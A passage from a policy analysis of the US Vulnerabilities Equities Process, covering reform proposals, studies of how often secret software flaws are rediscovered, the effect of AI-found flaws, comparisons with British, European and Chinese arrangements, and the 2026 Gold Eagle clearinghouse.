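| *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile*, 2024 | Outsiders could not check whether agencies followed the rules | No change, but the intelligence agencies' inspector general would audit it | No such audit appears to be public |

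The review group wanted tighter limits than Obama adopted. It would have let agencies use a zero-day only in rare cases, briefly, and for "high priority intelligence collection". The White House instead let agencies keep flaws secret for a clear national security or law enforcement need, which gave the FBI an exception the group had not proposed. The group also recommended moving the NSA's defensive directorate into a separate agency within the Defense Department. The government did not do this, and Rogers later merged the directorate with other parts of the NSA.

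Schwartz and Knake's proposal to move only the secretariat to DHS attracted the most attention. It left a presidential order to specify who made the final decision, though CyberScoop reported that they wanted DHS to decide whether to disclose a flaw. DHS would have had the files on every dispute and could have made sure that notices went out on time, but it would not have gained a vote.

Mozilla supported the move because DHS had already built expertise and trust through its work with researchers and software makers. This is a good argument for letting DHS contact vendors after a decision, but a less persuasive one for giving it the records, since the secretariat also handles flaws that the government keeps secret, and the NSA had more experience with those. Schwartz and Knake gave the stronger reason, that people would doubt the NSA's neutrality even if it ran the process fairly.

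Some former intelligence staff objected to the reforms. In *Vulnerabilities Equities Reform That Makes Everyone (And No One) Happy*, Hennessey (2016), a former NSA lawyer, found some of the proposals useful and a few counterproductive. Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who had worked for the NSA and its British counterpart, opposed the whole process. They argued in Lawfare's *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* that any such review would put the United States at a disadvantage and give outsiders "a window into the US government's most sensitive operations".

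Aitel and Tait had a point about secrecy, since each additional agency that learns about a flaw could leak it. But their argument would apply to almost any outside check on the NSA. They also saw very few strategic reasons to disclose a flaw, a position that was harder to defend a year later, after WannaCry.

The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, agreed with much of the paper but thought an executive order would be too easy for a later president to reverse, so it wanted Congress to act. Five days after WannaCry began, a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced the PATCH Act, which would have written the board into law.

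The bill would have made the secretary of homeland security the chair, a bigger change than Schwartz and Knake had proposed. But the permanent members would have been DHS, the Commerce Department and four others with a direct interest in using flaws: the FBI, the Central Intelligence Agency, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence. DHS could therefore easily have lost a vote on the board it chaired, although other departments such as Energy could have joined for particular cases.

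Richard Ledgett, the NSA's recently retired deputy director, argued that disclosing every flaw would be dangerous and would not make networks secure. Schneier (2017), in *More on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, replied that Ledgett had shown only that security involves more than finding and disclosing flaws, which nobody disputed. Ledgett's argument also did little to discredit the PATCH Act, because the bill would have let the board keep some flaws secret.

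The White House did more to stop the bill by publishing the charter that November. Joyce said the charter filled the gaps the senators had been trying to address, and FCW found that it included many of the bill's provisions. In *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017), Andi Wilson, a policy analyst at New America's Open Technology Institute, welcomed the charter but warned that any administration could undo it "with the stroke of a pen".

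Wilson's warning still applies. The PATCH Act would have made the homeland security secretary chair of the board, and a president who wanted someone else would have had to ask Congress to change the law. For a defensive agency, losing that guarantee was probably the largest loss from the bill's failure.

Schwartz and Knake also wanted Congress to fund more research into flaws, regardless of who ran the board. An agency that decided to keep a flaw secret could then start looking for a replacement immediately and disclose the original once it had one. This might help CISA more than an additional vote would, because the NSA would have less to lose by agreeing to disclosure. It would also leave the government holding some secret flaw at almost all times.

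After the attempts to pass a law failed, Amy Gaudion, a law professor, proposed in *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* that the inspector general for the intelligence agencies audit the process. Schwartz and Knake had suggested something similar in 2016. An auditor with access to the secretariat's files could compare what the NSA recommended with what the board decided, and count how often a DHS objection changed the decision. But the inspector general's authority covers intelligence agencies, and CISA is not one. The auditor would probably need help from DHS's own inspector general to learn whether CISA had wanted to object and DHS had overruled it.

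## How long a retained flaw stays secret

When the NSA wants to keep a flaw, it can cite intelligence that most of the board has no way to check. DHS needs an argument that does not depend on that intelligence, and the best one is rediscovery, the chance that someone else will find the same flaw while the government keeps it secret. If a foreign service finds a flaw in hospital routers a year after the NSA does, it can attack hospitals that could have had a patch by then. If nobody else finds it, secrecy does not harm the hospitals unless someone steals the exploit, as happened with EternalBlue.

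In 2017, two teams tried to measure rediscovery. Their best-known figures are 5.7 percent a year and 12.7 percent. Each side of the argument can find support in both studies.

### A private group's exploits

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, using records that RAND had obtained from a private group that develops exploits, some of them for governments. They found that someone outside the group had publicly disclosed the underlying flaw for about 40 percent of the exploits.

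An agency with a stockpile would regularly discard exploits that were no longer secret. Ablon and Bogart therefore divided the 14 years into one-year periods and calculated what share of the group's stock other people had disclosed in each. The median was 5.76 percent for one-year periods and 0.87 percent for 90-day periods. An NSA official who wanted to keep a flaw for only three months could therefore cite odds of less than one in a hundred that someone else would disclose it in that time.

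The study also estimated how long an exploit stays secret, using a statistical method that allows for exploits still secret when the study ended. Of the 127 exploits in this analysis, half became public within about five years, and the average life expectancy was 6.9 years. A quarter lasted no more than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

The yearly rate and the life expectancy are hard to reconcile. If the risk of exposure is constant, as Ablon and Bogart assumed, an average life of 6.9 years implies that about 13.5 percent of exploits become public each year, more than twice the median rate of 5.7 percent. The gap may exist partly because a few years with many disclosures barely affect a median. The yearly count also seems to have included exploits whose status was uncertain and others that stopped working when the maker happened to rewrite the code,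 both of which the life expectancy estimate left out. An NSA official would naturally quote the 5.7 percent, but a CISA official could reply from the same report that half of these flaws were public within about five years.

The researchers tested whether the type of flaw, the operating system, open or closed code, or the method of attack predicted how long a flaw would stay secret. They found no statistically significant differences, though the sample may have been too small to detect real ones. Still, an official who told the board that a certain kind of flaw tends to stay hidden could not cite this study as support.

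The group had bought the flaws behind nine of its exploits from outsiders. Seven of the nine became public, after an average of about 17 months. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that bought flaws may be among the quickest to become public. The board never reviews flaws that agencies buy under restrictive agreements with sellers.

### Duplicate reports to software makers

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) instead used software makers' records, which show a duplicate when two people separately report the same flaw before the maker fixes it. The researchers examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted those with at least one duplicate from a different source.

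| Software | Flaws | With a duplicate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android phone software | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox browser | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL encryption software | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL figure is the least reliable because the project kept poor records of duplicates. Google's Neel Mehta and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only Mehta, so the count omits even this famous rediscovery.

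Herr and colleagues published these lower rates in October 2017 to correct the first version of their paper. In that version, published in July, they reported that other people rediscovered 15 to 20 percent of flaws within a year. They lowered the rates after checking the Chrome records by hand and finding that many duplicates came from Google's own automated testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

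In October they also withdrew their suggestion that rediscovery of secret government flaws might explain up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They had calculated that figure by applying their rates to an estimate of the NSA's stockpile by Jason Healey's group. They conceded that the calculation was only a guess, because no public research showed how the government's flaws differed from other people's.

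Their method probably misses many rediscoveries. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so the count leaves out anyone who would have found it three years later. But other features of the data could push the rediscovery rate up. Companies pay rewards for reports, which draws many people to the same popular programs, and some of them use several names to claim a reward more than once.

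### Why the two rates differ

The gap between the studies is widest over short periods. Within three months, 9.5 percent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 percent of the Android flaws had been found by someone else, compared with 0.87 percent of the private group's exploits. If DHS proposed a compromise that let the NSA keep a flaw for 90 days before disclosing it, the risk of rediscovery in that time would look substantial based on the software makers' records but trivial based on the RAND data.

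Herr and colleagues thought the RAND rate was too low, but much of the difference comes from what each team counted. The private group's exploits relied on flaws that skilled people had chosen and turned into working tools, and about 60 percent were in closed products, mostly Microsoft's. The flaws in the makers' records were in open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and automated tools had found some of them. Severity may also matter, since Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that it received duplicates for 16.9 percent of its most severe flaws and 28.1 percent of those in the next level down.

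The RAND sample is probably closer to what an intelligence agency keeps, which is a good reason to prefer it for decisions about flaws the NSA holds. But it comes from one group whose data remain secret, so other researchers can't check it.

For a defensive agency, the most serious gap in the evidence is that both teams could count only people who reported or published what they found. They would miss a foreign service that discovered a flaw and quietly used it. Russian military hackers exploited the Windows printing flaw for at least two years before Microsoft patched it, and during that time either method would have counted the flaw as undiscovered.

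Rediscovery can also help defenders. Many of the people in these counts reported the flaw to the maker, which then issued a patch. That patch would give a hospital the fix the government had held back, although the NSA would lose access to a target.

The most direct evidence about the NSA's own flaws is very thin. Herr and colleagues noted that others had already discovered and used one of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak. They advised scepticism about this 20 percent rate because nobody outside the government knows what share of the NSA's stockpile the leak contained.

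### The odds over several years

Small yearly risks add up when the government keeps a flaw for a long time. Let *r* be the chance that someone else finds the flaw in a given year, and assume that it never changes. The chance that nobody finds it in one year is 1 − *r*, and the chance that nobody finds it in *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The chance that someone does find it within *n* years is therefore:

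1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If a flaw has a 5.7 percent chance of being rediscovered each year, its chance of staying secret for seven years is 0.943 to the seventh power, or about 66 percent. The chance of rediscovery in that time is about 34 percent.

| Yearly rate | Origin of the rate | Found within 3 years | Found within 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Median year for the private group's exploits | 16% | 34% |
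| 12.7% | Duplicate reports, as corrected in October 2017 | 33% | 61% |
| 13.5% | Implied by an average life of 6.9 years | 35% | 64% |
| 20% | Top of the range published in July 2017 | 49% | 79% |

The 20 percent row needs the most caution, because the researchers replaced that range three months later. Of the corrected figures, only Android's is as high, and it is based on 17 months of data. The 12.7 percent row also goes beyond the evidence, because it uses a count that ended with each patch as a yearly rate.

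The assumption that the risk of rediscovery is constant may be wrong for a particular product. Heartbleed was in OpenSSL for two years before two teams found it within a few days of each other. The risk can rise suddenly for every flaw in a product when researchers take an interest in it or a new tool makes its code easier to search. An NSA official who argues that a flaw is safe because nobody has found it in five years is assuming that people will keep searching in the same way.

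### A simple model of the choice

Neither team modelled the government's choice, but a short calculation can show which facts matter most. Suppose the board is deciding whether to keep a flaw for one more year. Let *V* be the value of the intelligence that the government would lose by disclosing the flaw now, *q* the chance that anyone who rediscovers it will attack with it instead of reporting it, and *H* the harm they could do before owners install a patch. Keeping the flaw is worthwhile only if:

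*V* > *r* × *q* × *H*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intelligence from the hospital router flaw is worth $3 million a year, half of all finders would be hostile, and an attack would cost hospitals $100 million. Keeping the flaw secret then makes sense only if the yearly chance of rediscovery is below 6 percent. At 5.7 percent, the board should keep it secret because the expected harm is $2.85 million a year, slightly less than the intelligence is worth, but at 12.7 percent the harm rises to $6.35 million and the board should disclose the flaw.

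The choice of study decides the outcome in that example, but in many cases it wouldn't. If an attack would cost $1 billion, the limit falls to 0.6 percent, and disclosure is the better choice at every rate in the table. At $10 million, the limit rises to 60 percent, which makes secrecy better at every rate. The yearly rates in the table differ by less than a factor of four, while the harm could easily differ by a factor of 100 between an obscure accounting program and a router in half the country's hospitals. CISA may therefore gain more from showing how many hospitals use the router than from arguing about which study is right.

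The model assumes that officials can put a value on both intelligence and patients' safety, and it relies on the NSA's own estimate of *V*. It leaves out theft, which would increase the harm from secrecy, and attacks on computers that don't yet have a new patch, which would increase the harm from disclosure.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argued that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, a process working in good faith would rarely vote to disclose flaws from the NSA's stockpile. This conclusion also depends on the possible harm being modest, because even a 1 percent chance of rediscovery can justify disclosing a flaw if the harm would be great enough.

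### What AI has changed

Both studies describe a time when people, helped by automated tests, did most of the searching for flaws. By August 2026 GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, had issued more than 7,000 official identifiers for new flaws that year. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a GitHub employee thought this was an annual record for any organisation. She also said that reports written with AI were mostly worthless early in the year but had since become mostly valid.

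More reports do not prove that two searchers are more likely to find the same flaw. The best evidence of overlap comes from a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July. Ken Williams of Broadcom said that an organisation might find a flaw itself and then have an outsider report it months later. Maintainers of free software also described duplicates. Nobody at the forum appears to have given a rate, and no published study seems to have measured how often different models or teams find the same flaws.

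Some of the duplicates may come from people running the same model on the same code. Those finds might not be statistically independent, but that makes little difference to the board, because an adversary could use the model too. Herr and colleagues made a similar point about testing tools in 2017. They counted a rediscovery even when both finders had used the same tool, and argued that attackers were more likely to have a widely available tool.

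Cybersecurity Dive noted that AI models won't always find the same flaws in the same code. An attacker can make up for this by running a model many times. If each run independently had a 10 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, 50 runs would have a 99.5 percent chance of finding it. Williams said that the strongest models were still too expensive for some organisations, but a foreign intelligence service could probably afford them.

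The 2017 rates are therefore probably too low for ordinary software that a model can search, but they may still be reasonable for flaws that depend on rare equipment, secret code or unusual mathematics. Until someone measures the overlap, a CISA official can tell the board that the risk has probably risen, but not by how much.

### If flaws become plentiful

A greater risk of rediscovery raises *r* in the model, which strengthens the case for disclosure. Plentiful flaws could also strengthen it by lowering *V*. If the NSA can find another way into the foreign ministry for $200,000 within a few weeks, disclosing the router flaw costs the agency roughly that much, however valuable the ministry's messages are. The highest acceptable chance of rediscovery in the earlier example would then fall from 6 percent to 0.4 percent.

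A quick replacement is plausible for some targets. The private group took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit once it had found a usable flaw, not counting the time spent searching. But most flaws would be poor replacements. Robert Hansen of the security firm Rude Evidence told the CVE Program forum that the number of published flaws was growing much faster than the number attackers used. A thousand minor flaws in web software would not help the NSA get into a well-protected phone, so one good flaw for that kind of target could remain scarce and valuable.

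The NSA can also cite the abundance of flaws as a counterargument. If a router contains 50 serious flaws, fixing one leaves an attacker with 49. Ablon and Bogart observed that disclosing a flaw may give the public only modest protection when another usually exists. Rescorla (2005) had already doubted, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, that finding and patching flaws did much good in the long run.

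This counterargument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that attackers can replace a flaw as easily as the NSA can. If they can, the NSA loses little by disclosing the flaw, and the public gains little. If the NSA finds replacements more easily than criminals do, it still loses little, but the criminals lose a flaw that is harder for them to replace. The counterargument is strongest for a product with so many flaws that it needs replacing, but CISA would then do better to advise hospitals to get rid of it.

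Overloaded software makers are a more practical problem. Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that they might struggle to check reports before the usual publication deadlines. A flaw that the board disclosed would join the same queue, and hospitals could wait months for a patch. Abandoned software might never get one. CISA could shorten the wait by asking the NSA to send a proposed fix with its report. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80 percent of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no human changes, though Williams warned that models could also recommend weak fixes.

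### Changing the process to fit the flood

Healey and Daniel argued in September 2026 that the coming surge in AI-found flaws "demands changes" to how the United States retains flaws for offensive operations. Their call to move beyond the existing process has some credibility because both had defended the basic idea of weighing each flaw, and Daniel had run the board.

The board may have considered only about 43 flaws in fiscal 2023. With AI, agencies might submit 100 times as many, or about 360 for each monthly meeting. CISA would have five working days to respond to each submission, and a few analysts could not examine them all. They would have to accept most of the NSA's recommendations unread, so CISA would lose influence even though its rights had not changed.

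Annual reassessment would also be too slow if flaws became public much sooner. If the average life of a secret flaw fell from 6.9 years to one year, and the risk of disclosure were constant over time, about 63 percent of flaws would become public before the board first reassessed them. With reassessment every three months, about 22 percent would.

Shorter exploit lives might not shrink the stockpile. An agency that always wanted ten working exploits would need to replace one or two a year if they lasted 6.9 years on average, and ten a year if they lasted one. The board might then approve far more requests for secrecy, each for a shorter time. DHS could reasonably accept that in exchange for fixed expiry dates, after which the NSA would have to disclose a flaw or justify its secrecy again.

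### Whether better evidence gives CISA influence

The charter sets no level of rediscovery risk at which the board must disclose a flaw, so CISA could present an excellent study of rediscovery and still lose the vote. The NSA could also accept an average rediscovery rate but argue that the flaw under review is much harder to find than most.

Evidence about the particular flaw would be harder to dismiss. CISA's analysts already use a leading AI model in their work. They could give a widely available model the affected product, without hinting at the flaw, and see whether it finds the problem. If the model found it, the NSA could hardly argue that nobody else would. If it didn't, CISA would have learned much less, since another model or a more patient attacker might succeed. The analysts would need to run the test on secure computers, because using a commercial service could reveal which product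 interested the government.

A successful test would strengthen CISA's argument, but it might not change the NSA's recommendation or the board's decision. To give the result more force, the board could, for example, require disclosure of any flaw that a commercially available model can find, unless a large majority votes to keep it secret. CISA could then shift the burden of proof with its own work, which the published charter does not let it do.

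The most useful data may already exist within the process. The board reassesses retained flaws every year, so the secretariat should be able to count how many were later found by others and how long that took. The count would miss discoveries that foreign services kept secret, but it would cover the flaws the government retained, which neither team could study in 2017. The secretariat does not appear to have published such a count, and CISA would have to ask the NSA for the records.

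## How other countries divide the decision

CISA argues for disclosure as an agency separate from the NSA. Britain's equivalent, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and NCSC officials chair the meetings that decide whether to disclose a flaw. Germany places its defensive agency, the BSI, under the ministry that also runs the federal police. China requires companies to report flaws in their products to the state. If a defensive agency's place in government affects which flaws get fixed, results should differ across these countries.

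### British defenders chair the meetings

Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is the British counterpart of the NSA. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in 2016, advises companies and helps them after attacks. On 29 November 2018, a year after the American charter, the two published an outline of their "Equities Process". Werner (2018) reports in *U.K. cybersecurity agency mounts transparency push* that they hoped to prevent attacks like WannaCry. The NCSC acknowledged in its announcement that "we do not disclose every vulnerability we find".

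Ian Levy, then the centre's technical director, said the default was to disclose and that "there has to be a very good reason not to", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*. The two reasons he gave were an overriding intelligence case and a risk that disclosure would make the product's users less safe. That risk could arise with old equipment that nobody can patch.

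IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* describes three bodies that handle the decisions:

- The Equities Technical Panel consists of specialists from across the intelligence agencies.
- The Equity Board adds officials from other departments "as required". Its chair is a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, who answers to the NCSC's chief executive in that role.
- The Equities Oversight Committee, which the chief executive chairs, checks that the process is working and can take up cases the board passes to it.

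According to GCHQ text quoted by Tech Monitor, the committee advises the chief executive on those cases, which suggests that the chief executive makes the final decision. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that NCSC staff take part at every stage and that officials review each decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears.

If GCHQ found the flaw in the hospital router, NCSC specialists could examine it before anyone settled on a recommendation. A defender would probably chair the board, and a disputed case would go to the head of the defensive agency. In the United States, DHS would have five working days to respond and would have to appeal to White House officials.

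However, the NCSC's chief executive works under GCHQ's director, who is also responsible for collecting intelligence. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the director can overrule the chief executive's decision about a flaw. Britain's health department would take part only if someone decided the case required it. No British defensive agency outside the intelligence services has a standing seat like that of DHS.

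The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, objected that the people making the decisions came almost exclusively from the British intelligence community. The NCSC's staff also work for an intelligence agency, but their job is defense, and they have a stronger formal position than their American counterparts.

### What the British inspectors found

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how public bodies use surveillance powers. In November 2018, GCHQ invited the Commissioner's office, IPCO, to oversee the equities process (IPCO, 2018). This oversight was voluntary until 8 December 2022, when regulations made it a legal duty (IPCO, *The Equities Process*). A minister had presented the regulations to the House of Lords the previous month (Parallel Parliament, 2022). The Commissioner can now audit, inspect and investigate the process, but the regulations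 do not include a power to reverse a decision.

Inspectors have read individual decisions and, in their reports for 2019 to 2022, consistently found them careful or well reasoned. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2020* also praised the "openness to challenge and debate" at a board meeting inspectors had watched. The praise is encouraging, though officials may argue more openly when they know an inspector is present.

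In 2019 IPCO recommended that decisions refer to the NCSC's assessments of cyber risk where these affected the danger of keeping a flaw secret. A year later it found that GCHQ had "a wealth of information" about those risks and again recommended that decisions refer to it more explicitly. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so its knowledge was available in-house, but the files on these decisions did not always show that anyone had used it.

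This may have been only a record-keeping failure. The inspectors also found in 2020 that an outsider could not tell from the records how officials had reached a decision. GCHQ then improved the records, and IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2021* calls them clear and comprehensive.

In 2019, IPCO also questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of its decisions over time, a criticism that applies to any process that considers flaws one at a time. Suppose an agency keeps ten flaws, and each has a 5.7 percent chance of rediscovery in a year, the lower rate from the RAND study. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that someone finds at least one that year is about 44 percent. A board could reasonably approve keeping each flaw and still end up with a total risk that it would have rejected.

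The 2019 inspectors also wanted better oversight by ministers. GCHQ was due to send its first annual report on the process to the Foreign Secretary, who has a legal duty to consider the security of telecommunications systems. By 2022 the oversight committee was receiving more detailed written updates before its meetings.

IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2022* raises a problem that also arose with the San Bernardino iPhone. GCHQ runs the process for the whole government, but other public bodies also discover or acquire flaws. The inspectors asked GCHQ how it made sure the process considered those flaws too. If a police force buys a hacking tool and never tells GCHQ about the flaw behind it, for example, a strong position for the NCSC in the process is of little use.

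The inspectors depend on funding and cooperation. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the equities process among the duties the office has taken on without extra funding. Its budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4 percent less than the year before, and IPCO warned that more cuts could mean fewer or less thorough inspections. In July 2024 the Foreign Secretary refused to give IPCO documents in an unrelated matter, the first refusal by any public authority. His successor released them that September, after the Commissioner formally requested them under his power to compel disclosure.

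The United States has no published review of individual decisions equivalent to the British reports. Gaudion's proposed audit would come closest. But the British reports don't show how often the NCSC persuaded other participants to disclose a flaw they wanted to keep secret.

### Two glimpses of British outcomes

In May 2019 Microsoft credited the NCSC with reporting BlueKeep, a flaw in the remote desktop feature of older versions of Windows. Malicious software could have used it to spread between computers without any action by their owners, as WannaCry had done. The flaw would have been valuable to an intelligence agency, so the report is good evidence that a defensive agency inside GCHQ can disclose a serious flaw. It doesn't show whether the NCSC had to overcome objections from GCHQ's intelligence staff, because nobody has published their position.

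The other case is harder to interpret. The Record reported on a heavily redacted passage by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee about an investigation that GCHQ disclosed to the committee in late 2022. GCHQ had concluded that an unacceptable cyber-security risk left it "no option" under its equities process but to take a step that the committee redacted. GCHQ may have given up something useful to protect British systems. If so, the process limited what the agency could do, although the unredacted text does not show who insisted on the step.

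### Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and Germany

| Country | Where the civilian cyber agency sits | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Inside GCHQ | A judicial commissioner inspects decisions |
| Canada | Inside the signals intelligence agency | A review agency can examine the agency's work |
| Australia | Inside the signals intelligence agency | An inspector-general oversees the agency |
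| Netherlands | Under the justice and security ministry | A judge must approve delays in reporting flaws found by police |
| Germany | Under the interior ministry | Courts can rule on the duty to weigh the risk |

Canada and Australia have the same basic structure as Britain. Canada's Communications Security Establishment and the Australian Signals Directorate each contain their country's national cyber centre, and in 2019 both published short accounts of how they handle flaws. Their reviewers have broad powers, but that alone does not show that anyone regularly inspects decisions to keep flaws secret.

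The Netherlands gives the strongest role to someone outside the agencies, though only in criminal investigations. Under a law that took effect in 2019, a prosecutor who learns of an unknown flaw through police hacking must have the maker notified. The prosecutor can delay notification only for a compelling investigative reason and with an investigating judge's approval. An American equivalent would have required the FBI to persuade a judge before keeping the Tor Browser flaw from Mozilla. But the Dutch rule has the same gap as the American one, since police can buy a tool from a company that does not reveal which flaws it uses.

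Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is separate from the intelligence services. The interior ministry oversees it, along with the federal police and an office that develops surveillance tools for the security agencies. The interior minister could therefore settle a dispute among them before the BSI's view reached the rest of the government, much as DHS could overrule CISA.

In June 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court decided that the state has a duty to protect people from security flaws unknown to the maker. Before the police keep such a flaw for surveillance, the authorities must weigh its usefulness against the danger that others will find and exploit it. The coalition that took office that December promised to put a more independent BSI in charge of getting flaws fixed, but the coalition collapsed in November 2024, apparently without passing a law to do so. Germany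 has no published national board comparable to the American one.

### China's 48-hour rule

Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies that supply network products there to report security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them, and to fix them promptly. The rule also restricts publishing flaws before a fix exists and bars people from giving undisclosed details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

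The ministry has pressured companies to comply. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record events, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain it. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

A central collection of vulnerability reports could help defenders warn hospitals and power companies, but it would also give spies a list of flaws that most owners had not yet patched. In the Atlantic Council's 2023 report *Sleight of Hand*, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares reports with China's national computer emergency team, whose partners included a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. This is good evidence that intelligence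 officers have a way to get the reports, but not that they have used a particular report in an attack.

Microsoft went further in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report*, saying that Chinese state hackers' increased use of zero-days probably reflected the rule's first full year. The timing fits, but the hackers could also have become more skilled or bought more flaws. Stronger evidence would be a case in which state hackers began using a flaw days after a company reported it to the ministry and before a patch came out.

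Under China's rule, unlike American retention, the maker knows about the flaw and can work on a fix. An intelligence agency would gain a head start of days or months rather than a secret that might last for years. But the head start would apply to every flaw companies reported, and the published rule has no step at which a defensive agency can object.

### Should defenders work inside an intelligence agency?

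The best argument for the British arrangement is that NCSC analysts have the clearances and can talk to the people who found the flaw, while CISA has to rely on what the NSA puts in its submission. NCSC analysts can also learn how attackers work from colleagues who break into foreign networks. Another argument is that a smaller country might struggle to hire enough specialists for two separate agencies.

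The argument against housing the NCSC in an intelligence service is that its defenders share a director, a budget and often a career path with the people they need to challenge. An NCSC official who loses an argument has no separate cabinet department to take up the case, whereas a CISA official has DHS. Companies and researchers may also hesitate to report flaws to an arm of an intelligence service. CISA can reassure them that the American charter exempts their reports from the board's review.

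The NSA's history supports both sides. If the release rate it claimed for its internal review is accurate, the agency disclosed flaws frequently while it had defenders in-house. But it also kept EternalBlue for years. Internal defenders may be able to get most flaws disclosed, but not the few that matter most to the agency's operators.

In Britain, an official responsible for cyber defense chairs the review and an outside inspector reads the files, neither of which was true of the NSA's internal review. The United States could adopt both practices without moving CISA into the NSA. It could also post a few CISA analysts at the NSA to examine flaws before submission, while they continued to report to DHS. The analysts would then have much of the NCSC's access and still have a department willing to appeal on their behalf.

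### Why the results can't be compared

A fair test would compare how often each country discloses the flaws its agencies find, how serious those flaws are and how long officials wait before disclosing them. No country publishes all of this. The few American figures leave out severity and delay, and the British inspectors' findings for 2019 to 2022 don't include how many flaws were disclosed or retained.

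Even complete totals could be misleading. The NSA and GCHQ share intelligence closely, so a flaw that GCHQ wants to keep secret may become public because the NSA reports it. Britain would then record a decision to retain and the United States a decision to disclose, although the flaw was no longer secret for either government. An agency that searches mostly for flaws in its own government's equipment would also disclose a larger share of what it finds than one that searches mostly for ways into foreign networks, regardless of who chaired its board.

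A comparison within one country would avoid some of these problems. IPCO's inspectors can already see the decisions and the reasons for them. If the records include the technical panel's first recommendations, the inspectors could count how often a board with an NCSC chair changed them, and publish a total covering several years.

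## Who handles AI-found flaws and tests AI models in 2026

In Britain, officials responsible for cyber defence chair the meetings on secret flaws. The United States gave agencies other than CISA the lead in two arrangements for AI that it set up in 2026. It put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds, and it gave the NSA's director the power to decide which AI models are good enough at hacking to qualify for early government access. CISA takes part in both.

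President Trump created both arrangements when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention the equities process. It divides the work as follows, with the NSA acting for the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department).

| Agency | Clearinghouse for AI-found flaws | Testing of AI models |
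|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Forms it | Helps design the tests and the terms of access |
| NSA | Advises the Treasury | Helps design both, and its director decides which models qualify |
| CISA | Advises the Treasury | Helps design both, and advises on which models qualify |
| National Cyber Director | Advises the Treasury | Advises on both |
| Commerce Department | No stated role | Advises on the design |

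### How a flaw moves through Gold Eagle

The White House opened the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. If an independent researcher then used an AI model to find the flaw in the hospital router, they could report it to Gold Eagle through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that anyone could do this. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute hosts the VINCE website and CISA sponsors it. The site accepts anonymous reports.

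Gold Eagle's software checks whether the flaw is real and whether someone has already reported it. Paul Ruggiero of the institute said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that automation and AI would also rank the reports. VINCE would then pass them to the institute's coordination centre, CERT/CC, for possible disclosure.

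The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that a senior White House official described this stage differently at the launch, saying that government and industry engineers would rank and fix the flaws. The software may do a first sort and the engineers the rest. The published descriptions don't establish whose view would prevail if CISA thought the router was urgent and the engineers disagreed.

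A report that meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure opens a case in VINCE, as Jamison reports in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). The coordinators can then work with the router's maker on a fix. CISA aims to publish at the same time as the maker and the researcher.

Gold Eagle should also help hospitals learn about the fix. In July its administrators were still building a system for sending out details of flaws without leaking them. Anyone can report a flaw, but organisations have to apply to take part in Gold Eagle. WaterISAC, a participant that shares security information among water utilities, promised in *(TLP:CLEAR) White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* to pass on anything its members could act on.

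CISA planned to move its own cases to a new platform. CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* gives a launch date of 17 September 2026 and a deadline of 17 November, after which anyone reporting a flaw to CISA must use the new platform.

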